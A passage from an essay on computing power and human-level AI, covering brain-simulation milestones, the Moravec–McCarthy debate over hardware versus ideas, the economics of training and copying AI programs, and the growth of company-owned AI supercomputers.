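| 2009, Dawn | Cat-scale cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 83 to 1,000 times |
| 2013, K computer | Random network | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times |
| 2023, graphics-processor cluster | Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 times |
| 2025, Fugaku | Mouse cortex, detailed cells | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times |
| 2026, LineShine | Human-scale brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported |

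The K computer team ran its simulation to test the software and the machine. It connected the simulated neurons at random and, according to RIKEN, did not expect to learn anything new about the brain. The cat-scale simulation had also been partly a hardware test, according to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*.

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that grew out of Blue Brain, ran from 2013 to 2023. Lu and colleagues write that the project built its whole-brain tools around The Virtual Brain, software that tracks the average activity of large groups of neurons. Models that tracked individual neurons were much smaller. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 2,300 in the real hemisphere.

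Lu and colleagues matched the human brain's number of neurons and also adjusted their model's parameters to fit measurements of brain activity. In a visual task, the model's activity had a correlation of more than 0.65 with that of the real brain. A correlation of 0.65 means that the model accounts for about 42% of the variation in the measurements. The resemblance is real, but a model fitted to brain activity can resemble it without working the way the brain does.

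The mouse simulation, built by the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and their partners, represents each neuron as a branching tree of many compartments and calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in each. Because of this detail, each of the 145,728 nodes (separate computing units) it used on Fugaku handled only about 60 neurons. The human-scale simulation on LineShine put about 4.7 million on each node, although LineShine's nodes are some forty times faster. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation a technical milestone and said it gave the team confidence that much larger models are achievable.

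Simulating a human brain at the mouse model's level of detail would be far beyond any existing machine. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses, a human brain's 100 trillion would require about 3,800 times as much, and running in real time would require another factor of 32, for a total of about 120,000 Fugakus. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that a human brain with five compartments per neuron would need far less, a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which is nominally equal to about 450 Fugakus. Much of the difference arises because the mouse simulation used less than 2% of Fugaku's speed. Counting only the operations it performed reduces the human requirement to about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or four to five Colossuses.

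Researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre and their partners hope to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's exascale supercomputer. Futurism reported that they had shown this was possible, but the evidence in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) is an extrapolation. The paper's largest actual simulation, on the Italian machine Leonardo, had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, about 1% of the neurons and 3% of the synapses planned for JUPITER. To estimate the memory larger networks would need, the researchers had four processes build their shares of the network as though the rest existed, without simulating any activity. The results suggest that a cortex-sized network would fit in memory, but they don't show how fast it would run. The test network also had random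 connections.

Futurism quotes Markus Diesmann, who led the K computer simulation and worked on the JUPITER study, as saying that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones". If he is right, experiments on small networks cannot replace experiments on large ones, and brain researchers have a good reason to want the largest machines. But a large network that behaves differently from a small one might still not behave like a brain.

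### The forecasts and how they fared

Several people expected a simulated human brain before 2020. In 2009, Markram said "we can do it in 10 years". The same year, Modha predicted that a near-real-time simulation at human scale might become possible in 2019, on a 1 exaflop/s machine with 4 petabytes of memory.

In March 2012, Pradeep Dubey of Intel told an industry panel that a complete simulation of a human brain was five or six years away (Clarke, 2012, *Panel ponders many-core ICs tripping 'the singularity'*). He reasoned that a petaflop/s machine (10^15 FLOP/s) could already simulate a cat's brain, that a human brain has 20 to 30 times as many neurons and 1,000 times as many synapses, and that an exaflop/s machine could therefore simulate it. His claim about the cat assumed that IBM's simulation was a working brain. The factor of 1,000 also looks too large. IBM's model had 8.6 trillion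 synapses, and published totals for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, which is 12 to 116 times as many.

In 2013, Diesmann reasoned that if a machine like the K computer could represent 1% of the brain's network, exascale machines could simulate the whole network at the level of individual neurons and synapses. He hoped such machines would be available within a decade.

Frontier passed 1 exaflop/s in 2022, so Diesmann's date for the hardware was right, while Modha's was three years too early and Dubey's four or five. The human-scale simulations of 2023 and 2026 largely confirm the predictions about size. The prediction of near-real-time speed was less accurate. The 2023 model took at least 65 times as long as a real brain, so simulating twenty years of experience would take at least 1,300 years. Markram's forecast failed if he meant a working brain, and so did Dubey's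 if "complete" meant more than the right number of parts.

At the 2012 panel, Ian Oliver of the chip designer Imagination Technologies objected that simulating a brain is not the same as thinking. That matters little here, since a simulation that solved problems as well as a person would be human-level AI whether or not anyone called it thinking. According to Clarke's report, Oliver also suspected that engineers had the wrong model of the brain's memory. Nothing in the later simulations shows that he was wrong, and a larger machine cannot correct such a mistake.

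### What the models lack

A working copy of a brain needs a wiring map, and human-scale models have only a coarse one. Lu and colleagues used scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across. In the cortex, each cube contains about 830,000 simulated neurons. The scans provide an estimate of how strongly two cubes are connected, and the program picks the individual connections at random. If memories and skills depend on exactly which neurons connect, a model built this way starts without them. Even the total number of connections is uncertain. Lu and colleagues give 1,000 trillion synapses for the adult brain, ten times Feng and colleagues' figure. RIKEN's statement that the K computer simulated 1% of the network fits the higher figure, but the lower figure would make it 10%.

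Data on the properties of individual cells and synapses are also missing. Two neurons with the same wiring can behave differently if they have different thresholds, ion channels or synaptic strengths. Feng and colleagues drew the strengths and delays of the synapses in their model at random from a bell curve. The mouse team could do better because it had the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections.

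Unlike a brain, the largest simulation does not learn. Feng and colleagues fixed its synapses because, they write, there is too little biological evidence to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain. This also saved memory. If a synapse is random and never changes, the program can store the starting number of a random-number generator and recreate the synapse each time a spike arrives. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method would not work for a real wiring map, which no random-number generator can reproduce, or for synapses that change with experience. A human-scale simulation that could learn would therefore need far more memory. The cat-scale simulation of 2009 did include synapses that could change, but it had less than a tenth as many synapses as the largest simulation.

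Finally, researchers need a way to tell whether a simulation is correct. Feng and colleagues compared the firing of 5,638 simulated neurons in epileptic and normal versions of their model, and found it more irregular in the epileptic version, as expected of epilepsy. But models with very different wiring might pass the same test. Feng and colleagues also point out that no single technique yet records individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together, and that the output of such simulations does not match brain scans well. A serious error in a simulation could therefore go unnoticed for years.

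### Whether faster scanning would be enough

Defenders of brain simulation can reply that these are data problems, which better instruments will solve. Feng and colleagues take roughly this position, and expect better recordings and better methods of fitting models to data to narrow the gaps. On this view, supercomputers are already powerful enough, and simulation will succeed once the measurements are good enough.

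Researchers have already mapped the wiring of some small animals' brains, which lets them test simulations, and the results for the fruit fly are encouraging. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses that Shiu and colleagues built from FlyWire, a map of the fly's brain. The model uses the same simple point neurons that Markram objected to, yet activating its sugar- and water-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to those tastes. An accurate wiring map can evidently make up for much missing detail about cells, at least for a simple response.

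The nematode *C. elegans* is a reason not to expect too much from a map of an animal's neural wiring alone. By 2020, no simulation had fully reproduced the worm's behaviour. Researchers have since connected BAAIWorm, a detailed model of the circuits that link the worm's senses to its movements, to a simulated body in a simulated environment. This is a substantial advance, but it came about four decades after the worm's wiring map was published.

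The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that emulations of the worm and the fly would fit on a single modern graphics processor, and that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of them. A shortage of data has held up these simulations much more than the size of the computer. Computer size would matter most for the human brain, which would also require a map covering about two million times as many synapses as the fly model contains.

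Faster scanning could produce such a map and might reveal some of the cells' properties, such as their shapes and types. It could not directly show how synapses change with experience, because a scan of preserved tissue captures a single moment. To find that out, researchers would have to record living brains as they learn, over periods from seconds to months, and then check whether a simulation learns the same things.

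## Moravec's argument that AI must wait for cheap machines

Whether researchers copy a brain or write a program from scratch, someone has to pay for the computer. Moravec expected supercomputers to be fast enough for human-level AI by about 2008, but he did not expect their owners to use them for it. His argument runs as follows:

1. The largest machines cost tens of millions of dollars.
2. Their owners have more valuable uses for them than imitating one person, mainly physical simulations that no cheaper machine can do.
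3. Machines that do what people do make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when the "brain" costs about $1,000.
4. AI therefore advances with the hardware that ordinary researchers can afford.

Moravec asked why anyone would "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. This economic argument explains why AI researchers would have to make do with small machines, but it does not show that faster machines would have helped them. Moravec turned to the history of the field for that evidence.

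### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec wrote that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Their first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, and the US government kept funding the field only moderately, in case it suddenly succeeded. Support for military-related research fell sharply when the Vietnam War ended. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that the money available fell as fast as computing became cheaper. The table lists his examples.

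| Period | Typical AI machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
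| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so they began to get faster ones as prices fell. The computing power available to AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, roughly doubling every year. In the same period computers began to recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so the same proof would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

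Moravec had been complaining about slow machines since his time at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that AI researchers' computers were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average, to a picture of a million points. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 such operations a second, which would make it 1.6 million times faster than the PDP-10. He then divided this figure by about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to the whole picture.

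Moravec concluded that AI research had centred on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". The largest scientific machines ran about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost around $10 million. Even one of those would have been 1,000 times too slow to match human vision by his lower figure, so the choice between large and cheap machines hardly mattered for that goal in the 1970s, but it mattered a good deal for research. Moravec's program for steering a robot vehicle needed several minutes for each image, and he often waited hours to find out whether a change had helped. He left some promising ideas untried because they would have stretched a run to days or weeks.

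At that time Moravec wanted a large machine made of a million small linked processors, and he expected their total price to fall from about $1 billion to $1 million in ten years. (By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million MIPS would have cost about $1 billion.) Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had first imagined an Apollo-scale effort in which researchers would evolve the software on the machine as it grew. By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such project was coming, and by the mid-1980s he doubted that anyone would build even one supercomputer for AI. He then worked out when a $10,000 computer would be fast enough. His view that AI must wait for cheap hardware was in this sense a judgement about funding, and it would no longer apply if somebody bought AI researchers a very large machine.

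### McCarthy's explanation of the same record

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, blamed the slow progress on missing ideas rather than slow computers. He had founded the university's AI project in 1963. Its goal, according to a passage by Moravec that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, which it failed to do. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Moravec, by contrast, estimated in 1998 that AI researchers' machines of that period were about a hundred million times too slow.

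The two men had argued about this in May 1976, when Moravec made an early version of his case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). McCarthy replied the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought existing computers, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also saw no guarantee that existing ideas would be adequate even on machines a billion times faster. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in speed that Moravec wanted.

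McCarthy also proposed a test of whether brute force could solve vision. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture would take a PDP-10 about 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force were enough, he should have been able to demonstrate it. The objection is strong because a slow computer with the right program still gets the right answer but takes longer.

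McCarthy was right that nobody had the program, but Moravec's account of waiting hours for each result suggests that computers were also too slow to search for it by trial and error. Trying a hundred programs at two days each would take half a year on a PDP-10 with no other users. Moravec estimated that time-sharing cut each user's power to about a tenth, which turns half a year into five years.

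In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec granted that the idea of sufficient hardware "can seem plausible for reasoning" but called it "preposterous for sensing". Human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A 1 MIPS machine could execute at most one instruction per byte, whereas robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect a single edge. This argument seems decisive for sight and hearing, and McCarthy himself had said only "perhaps" about vision. It is weaker for work such as proving theorems, where the input may be a page of text. Nobody has shown a program that reasons as well as a person on a 1 MIPS machine, but that does not refute McCarthy, because his defenders can attribute every failure to undiscovered ideas.

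### What large machines did for chess

Moravec described chess as an exception, an area of AI where researchers did get large machines. Computer companies lent them because a winning program brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. In a reply to his critics, he explained that the Control Data and Cray machines that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used.

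Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Moravec estimated Deep Blue's power at 3 million MIPS, about 6,000 times what other AI programs had in 1998. He credited forty years of progress in computer chess to a few good ideas, stored openings and endgames, careful scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. He also named oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, but that work is secret, so it is poor evidence.

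The chess record supports Moravec's belief that speed matters. It also counts against his claim that nobody would use a large machine for something a person can do, since IBM did so when the publicity justified it. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on the paper, guessed that reprogrammable chips at $20 each could already reproduce Deep Blue's 256 chess processors for under $6,000. If so, cheap hardware was only about a year behind Deep Blue.

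McCarthy wrote that chess programs succeed by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and that people who understood the game's intellectual mechanisms better could write equally strong programs that compute far less. He compared computer chess contests to races between fruit flies bred by geneticists.

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed machine speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to be the limit there, and had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. The physicist Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and that it had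 achieved little.

Moravec conceded to Hanson that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress under existing conditions. The best evidence in his paper comes from programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, they relied on descriptions of letter shapes that people had written by hand, but above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Faster machines may therefore have been able to acquire some of the knowledge that Hanson's researchers lacked, although learning a typeface is much simpler than learning common sense.

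### A few large machines or many small ones

Moravec replied to Hanson that AI researchers could not have sped up progress by pooling their money, because the few million dollars spent on AI computers over several decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone maintained it. Cheaper special-purpose machines also disappointed. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but slow communication between them limited the program to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

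He then built a small model of the choice. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a computer that also costs $100,000 a year. The computers start at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the price of computing halves annually, so the hardware is ready in year 20. If only *n* researchers share the same computing budget, it is ready in about year

20 − log₂(1000/*n*)

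With 500 researchers that is year 19, with 125 it is year 17, and with ten, each with a $10 million machine, it is year 14 after rounding. Moravec left the dismissed researchers' salaries unspent, but spending them on computers too would gain only one more year in the ten-person case.

Giving ten people the hardware of a thousand thus saves about six years, and only if the ten can make all the discoveries that the thousand would have made. Moravec thought they could not, because many advances depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed a rule for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and their machines. He noted that if each extra researcher were at least as productive as the last, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers.

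The small gain also depends on prices halving every year. If they halved every two and a half years, the same concentration would bring the hardware forward by more than sixteen years. The model also assumes a fixed budget, but Moravec mentioned that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers far more computing power. He expected this to speed up the work, but less than proportionally.

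### Why nobody would pay for a large machine

Moravec was right about what supercomputers cost and who owned them in 1998. Bostrom reported that the US government had ordered a $94 million machine for nuclear weapons work, capable of 3 trillion operations per second, and an $85 million machine capable of 10 trillion. According to Moravec, most supercomputers were used to design weapons at the national laboratories or to break codes at the National Security Agency, and even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones.

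David Villa, who also commented on the paper, thought $20 million a reasonable price for proving that human-level AI was possible, since physicists spent far more on testing their theories. If that sum bought a machine close to human level, he added, $30 or $40 million might buy one that surpassed it, and that machine could help develop very cheap successors. Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, because the owner would also have to keep the computer "fed". He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which had very limited support until governments became interested in the bomb. Too few people, he said, saw a need for AI or thought it plausible that the investment would pay off.

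This is a weaker claim than the one in his paper, where he called it a waste to use a supercomputer to imitate a person. Here he said that funders did not believe the investment would pay off. Funders' beliefs can change faster than the price of computers, as xAI's later spending on Colossus shows.

In his forecast, Bostrom also allowed that AI researchers' extra wait of up to ten years could be shorter if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do. At the rates of progress he assumed, the price of a given speed falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in a decade. By then, the power of an $85 million machine would cost roughly $80,000 to $840,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. The price would take 16 to 25 years to fall to $1,000, and cheap cards reached Moravec's speed 13 to 20 years after supercomputers. So even if funders didn't change their minds, researchers could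 expect enough hardware well before it was cheap enough for households.

### What a machine worker is worth

The $1,000 figure is hard to defend on Moravec's own terms. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, an analysis for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) pointed out that a $1,000 "brain" working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour (assuming three years, or 6,240 hours). It could earn at least several hundred times that. Grace expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time it cost about $1 million, reasoning that a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker for three years should be worth about that much.

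Her $1 million figure assumes that the machine works long hours. Over three years, it would replace $312,000 of labour at 40 hours a week, or about $1.3 million if it ran continuously. To be worth $1 million, it must work roughly three-quarters of the time, which is feasible for a machine that needs no sleep, provided there is enough work for it. None of these sums allows for electricity or repairs. Still, a buyer who only needs the machine to cost less than a person would accept a price hundreds of times higher than Moravec's. Grace assumed that computing becomes ten times cheaper every four years, so a thousandfold higher price brings the date forward by twelve years.

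A supercomputer fails even this more generous test if it replaces just one person. A $20 million machine that runs nonstop for three years costs about $760 an hour, more than almost anyone earns.

By 2015, if Moravec's estimate of the brain was right, the price of running such a machine was no longer the obstacle. Grace converted his figure to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if he was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". That revolution had not happened, which is evidence that something besides the running cost was holding AI back. It could have been the missing ideas that McCarthy spoke of, or the much larger cost of training.

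### Training once and copying

When Moravec wrote of tying up a supercomputer for "one ersatz-human", he counted one worker per machine. But a trained program is software, and its owner can copy it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training a human-level program costs $1 billion. Spread over a million copies, that is $1,000 a copy, the very price that Moravec named for a machine "brain". In general, if training costs *T*, the hardware for each copy costs *h*, and *n* copies are in use, the cost per copy is

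*T*/*n* + *h*

If each copy is worth $1 million to its buyer, as in Grace's figures, and runs on $500,000 of hardware, the billion-dollar program breaks even at 2,000 copies.

Copying spreads the cost of training but does not reduce *h*. If a program needs a $20 million supercomputer to run as well as to train, every further copy needs another supercomputer, and Moravec's objection still applies. The ten researchers in his model are in this position, which is why he thought they might wait several more years for their results to become affordable. If running the program takes only a thousandth of the computing power, each copy needs about $20,000 of hardware, and the supercomputer can pay for itself long before a "brain" costs $1,000.

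Moravec suggested that a robot's computer might be a thousandth as powerful as the factory machines, perhaps supercomputers, that would train its programs. He observed that animals have to learn individually, but companies were already spending months or years training speech and text programs, and each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Bostrom likewise expected that once one AI had mastered a field, others could load its program and reach the same level immediately.

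Moravec's replies to his critics suggest how he reconciled the factory with the claim that supercomputers were too valuable for AI. He expected useful robots with modest computers to come first and grow into an industry larger than the information industry of the day. Market forces would then produce investment "dwarfing any government program". On this reading, he foresaw large machines for AI but thought sales of cheap ones would have to pay for them. The copying arithmetic does not require that order, because an investor who expects enough sales can pay for the training machine first.

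The factor of 1,000 may also be much too low. *Hans Moravec*, a page on an unofficial wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a human-level program would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to run and around 10^33 FLOPs to train. A factory computer 1,000 times as fast as the one that runs the program would take about three million years to train it. Training it in one year would require a computer about three billion times as fast as the one that runs it. The same page gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody should assume an AI needs the same processing power as a brain, just as nobody should assume it needs the same 20 watts. But if the ratio of training to running compute is anywhere near Cotra's, the arrival of human-level AI depends on the training machine, whose price has little to do with what one worker earns.

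Risk is the only part of Moravec's economic argument that still holds. The investor pays for training before anyone knows whether the program will work. If the chance of success is one in ten, a successful program must earn back ten times its training cost. If each copy sold contributes $1,000 towards training, the billion-dollar program would have to sell ten million copies instead of one million.

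## What today's largest AI machines are made of and who owns them

Technology companies now take that risk with tens of billions of dollars at a time. Their machines are larger than any government's, yet the chips inside descend from graphics cards for video games. Three experiments in 2012 and 2013 show how expensive and cheap hardware began to merge.

### Three experiments with neural networks

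A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and its parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between them. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained one with about a billion connections at Google. Training took three days on 1,000 ordinary servers with 16,000 processor cores in total, using ten million images from YouTube videos. Although the images had no labels, one unit came to respond to faces. After further training with labelled pictures, the network picked the right category 15.8% of the time in a test with about 20,000 categories, a 70% improvement on the previous best.

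A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reported in *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems* that they had trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four gaming cards each. ("COTS" means "commodity off-the-shelf".) They connected the machines with InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, because slower data transfer would have left the cards idle too much of the time. With 16 machines they could train a network of 11 billion connections.

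The cheapest of the three experiments had the greatest influence. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network of 60 million parameters trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet competition, which had 1,000 categories, the network's top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

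| Experiment | Hardware | Approximate hardware cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | 1,000 servers, 16,000 cores | $1 million to $5 million | Learned to detect faces without labels |
| Coates and colleagues, 2013 | 3 machines, 12 gaming cards | $20,000 to $33,000 | Trained a network of the same size |
| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | 2 gaming cards | $1,000 for the cards | Won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin |

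The lower costs for the first two come from a 2013 article in Wired, and the higher ones come from Nvidia, which had a financial interest because it sold the cards. By either pair of figures, the gaming cards were at least 50 times cheaper for a network of the same size.

This is good evidence for the cheap-hardware view, although the second team was repeating a known result, which is easier than finding one. Google's team had already shown that such a large network could learn something useful, and Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both projects.

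The competition result also supports the software view. Krizhevsky and colleagues succeeded with a thousandth of Google's budget or less because they had a better method for the task and a large set of labelled pictures. Hardware still limited them, though. They had to split their network between two cards because each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, and they expected to get better results just by waiting for faster cards and larger sets of pictures.

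### Why games paid for the chips

A computer drawing a video game must work out the colours of millions of pixels dozens of times a second, using nearly the same short calculation for each one. A graphics chip therefore has many simple arithmetic units working side by side, while an ordinary processor has a few complicated ones. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which also breaks down into a great many identical small calculations.

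Designing a chip costs a great deal up front. Video game players bought graphics cards by the million, so each buyer paid only a small part of that cost. AI researchers were too few to support a chip of their own, but they could use the cards made for games. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software also let them program the cards for general calculation without having to rewrite each problem as a graphics task.

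Once AI became a large market, chip makers designed products for it. Pilz and colleagues identify AI chips by features such as support for short number formats, dedicated units for multiplying tables of numbers, and very high memory bandwidth. These chips are much more expensive than gaming cards. The hardware of Colossus cost about $35,000 per AI chip, including the network and other equipment, which is about 70 times the price of a GTX 580. The equivalent figure for Summit, the leading machine of 2019, was about $7,200.

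AI chips are still commodities in the sense that they are mass-produced. Pilz and colleagues cite public estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 of its H100 chips in 2023 and 2 million in 2024. But the market is narrower than the market for gaming chips, and few buyers can afford AI chips in quantity. In its *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership, the research organisation Epoch AI attributes around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025 to five American companies.

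### Chips, links and power

AI chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, which feed them data. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a cabinet with 72 graphics processors, connected by links so fast that a program can treat them almost as one large chip. A slower network connects the cabinets.

In one common way of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then combine their results over the network, and all of them make the same adjustment before starting on the next examples. This happens many thousands of times. Unconnected gaming cards could not train a large model this way, even if their total arithmetic speed matched the machine's.

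Power also limits the size of the machine. According to the multipliers in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs about 1,740 watts once its share of the servers and network is included. Cooling and power conversion raise the total to between 2,100 and 2,400 watts. The heat is so great that the cooling equipment extends outside the buildings, and Epoch AI counts the fans in satellite images to estimate a site's computing power. Owners sometimes cannot wait for the electricity grid. According to Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale*, xAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

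Scientific supercomputers have the same basic parts as AI machines, and many now use the same chips. Tom's Hardware reports that 291 of the machines on the November 2026 TOP500 list have accelerators (graphics processors or similar chips). Germany's JUPITER uses Nvidia processors and Nvidia's InfiniBand network. LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, each with 304 cores.

Scientific supercomputers and AI machines differ mainly in the work they do and in their size. Many scientific programs need 64-bit numbers and read data from scattered places in memory, which leaves the processors idle while the data arrives. IT-Online reports that LineShine reached 22 petaflop/s on HPCG, a test designed to imitate such programs. That is less than 1% of its theoretical speed, whereas Pilz and colleagues assume that AI training reaches about 40%. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, while Epoch AI estimates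 that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts, about 30 times as much.

### How the machines grew

No public register of AI supercomputers exists, so Pilz and colleagues built a dataset of about 500 machines, covering 2019 to early 2025. They drew on company announcements, TOP500 entries and web searches, then calculated each machine's theoretical speed from the number and type of its chips. To measure growth, they used the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating.

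The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally to this growth. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. The table gives figures for the leading machine at four dates.

| Date | Leading machine | 16-bit FLOP/s | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
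|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, US government | 3.5 × 10^18 | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier, US government | 1.4 × 10^19 | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI | 2.4 × 10^19 | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 2.0 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

If speed grows 2.5-fold a year and cost grows 1.9-fold, the speed that a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years. Higher spending therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in speed (on a logarithmic scale) and better price-performance for about 30%. At that rate, a $200 million machine, the price of Summit, would have been about five times as fast as Summit by March 2025, while Colossus was 57 times as fast.

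Comparing the two machines directly makes price-performance look even less important. Colossus cost $35 for each trillion operations per second and Summit $58, so at Colossus's price, Summit's budget would have bought only 1.6 times Summit's speed. But governments often get discounts, and Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. The share of the speedup due to price is therefore uncertain, though only a large error would make falling prices the main cause.

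Two and a half years is also the slower rate in Moravec's model of pooled budgets. At that rate, a few well-equipped researchers gain more than sixteen years instead of six.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, but it does include about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Companies' share of the recorded computing power rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Pilz and colleagues consider this change too large to be an effect of the missing data. The real change may be larger, because companies disclose less than governments do.

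Pilz and colleagues attribute the faster growth of company-owned machines to a cycle in which AI products attracted investment, which paid for larger machines, which led to better products. The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the speed of Colossus.

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to forecast a machine equal to 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and one equal to a million in June 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had reached the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026, and its latest estimate for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million. The largest sites therefore appear to be ahead of the forecast, though the comparison is approximate because Epoch AI measures 8-bit speed and Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing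 power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why the TOP500 barely moved

While AI data centres grew, the traditional supercomputer ranking almost stopped changing. LineShine still leads the list that TOP500 (2026) published on 16 November, which has 27 new machines, a record low. The list a year earlier had 45, according to the trade publication The Next Platform (2025). It also reports that some scientific machines are missing, because China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not submit results.

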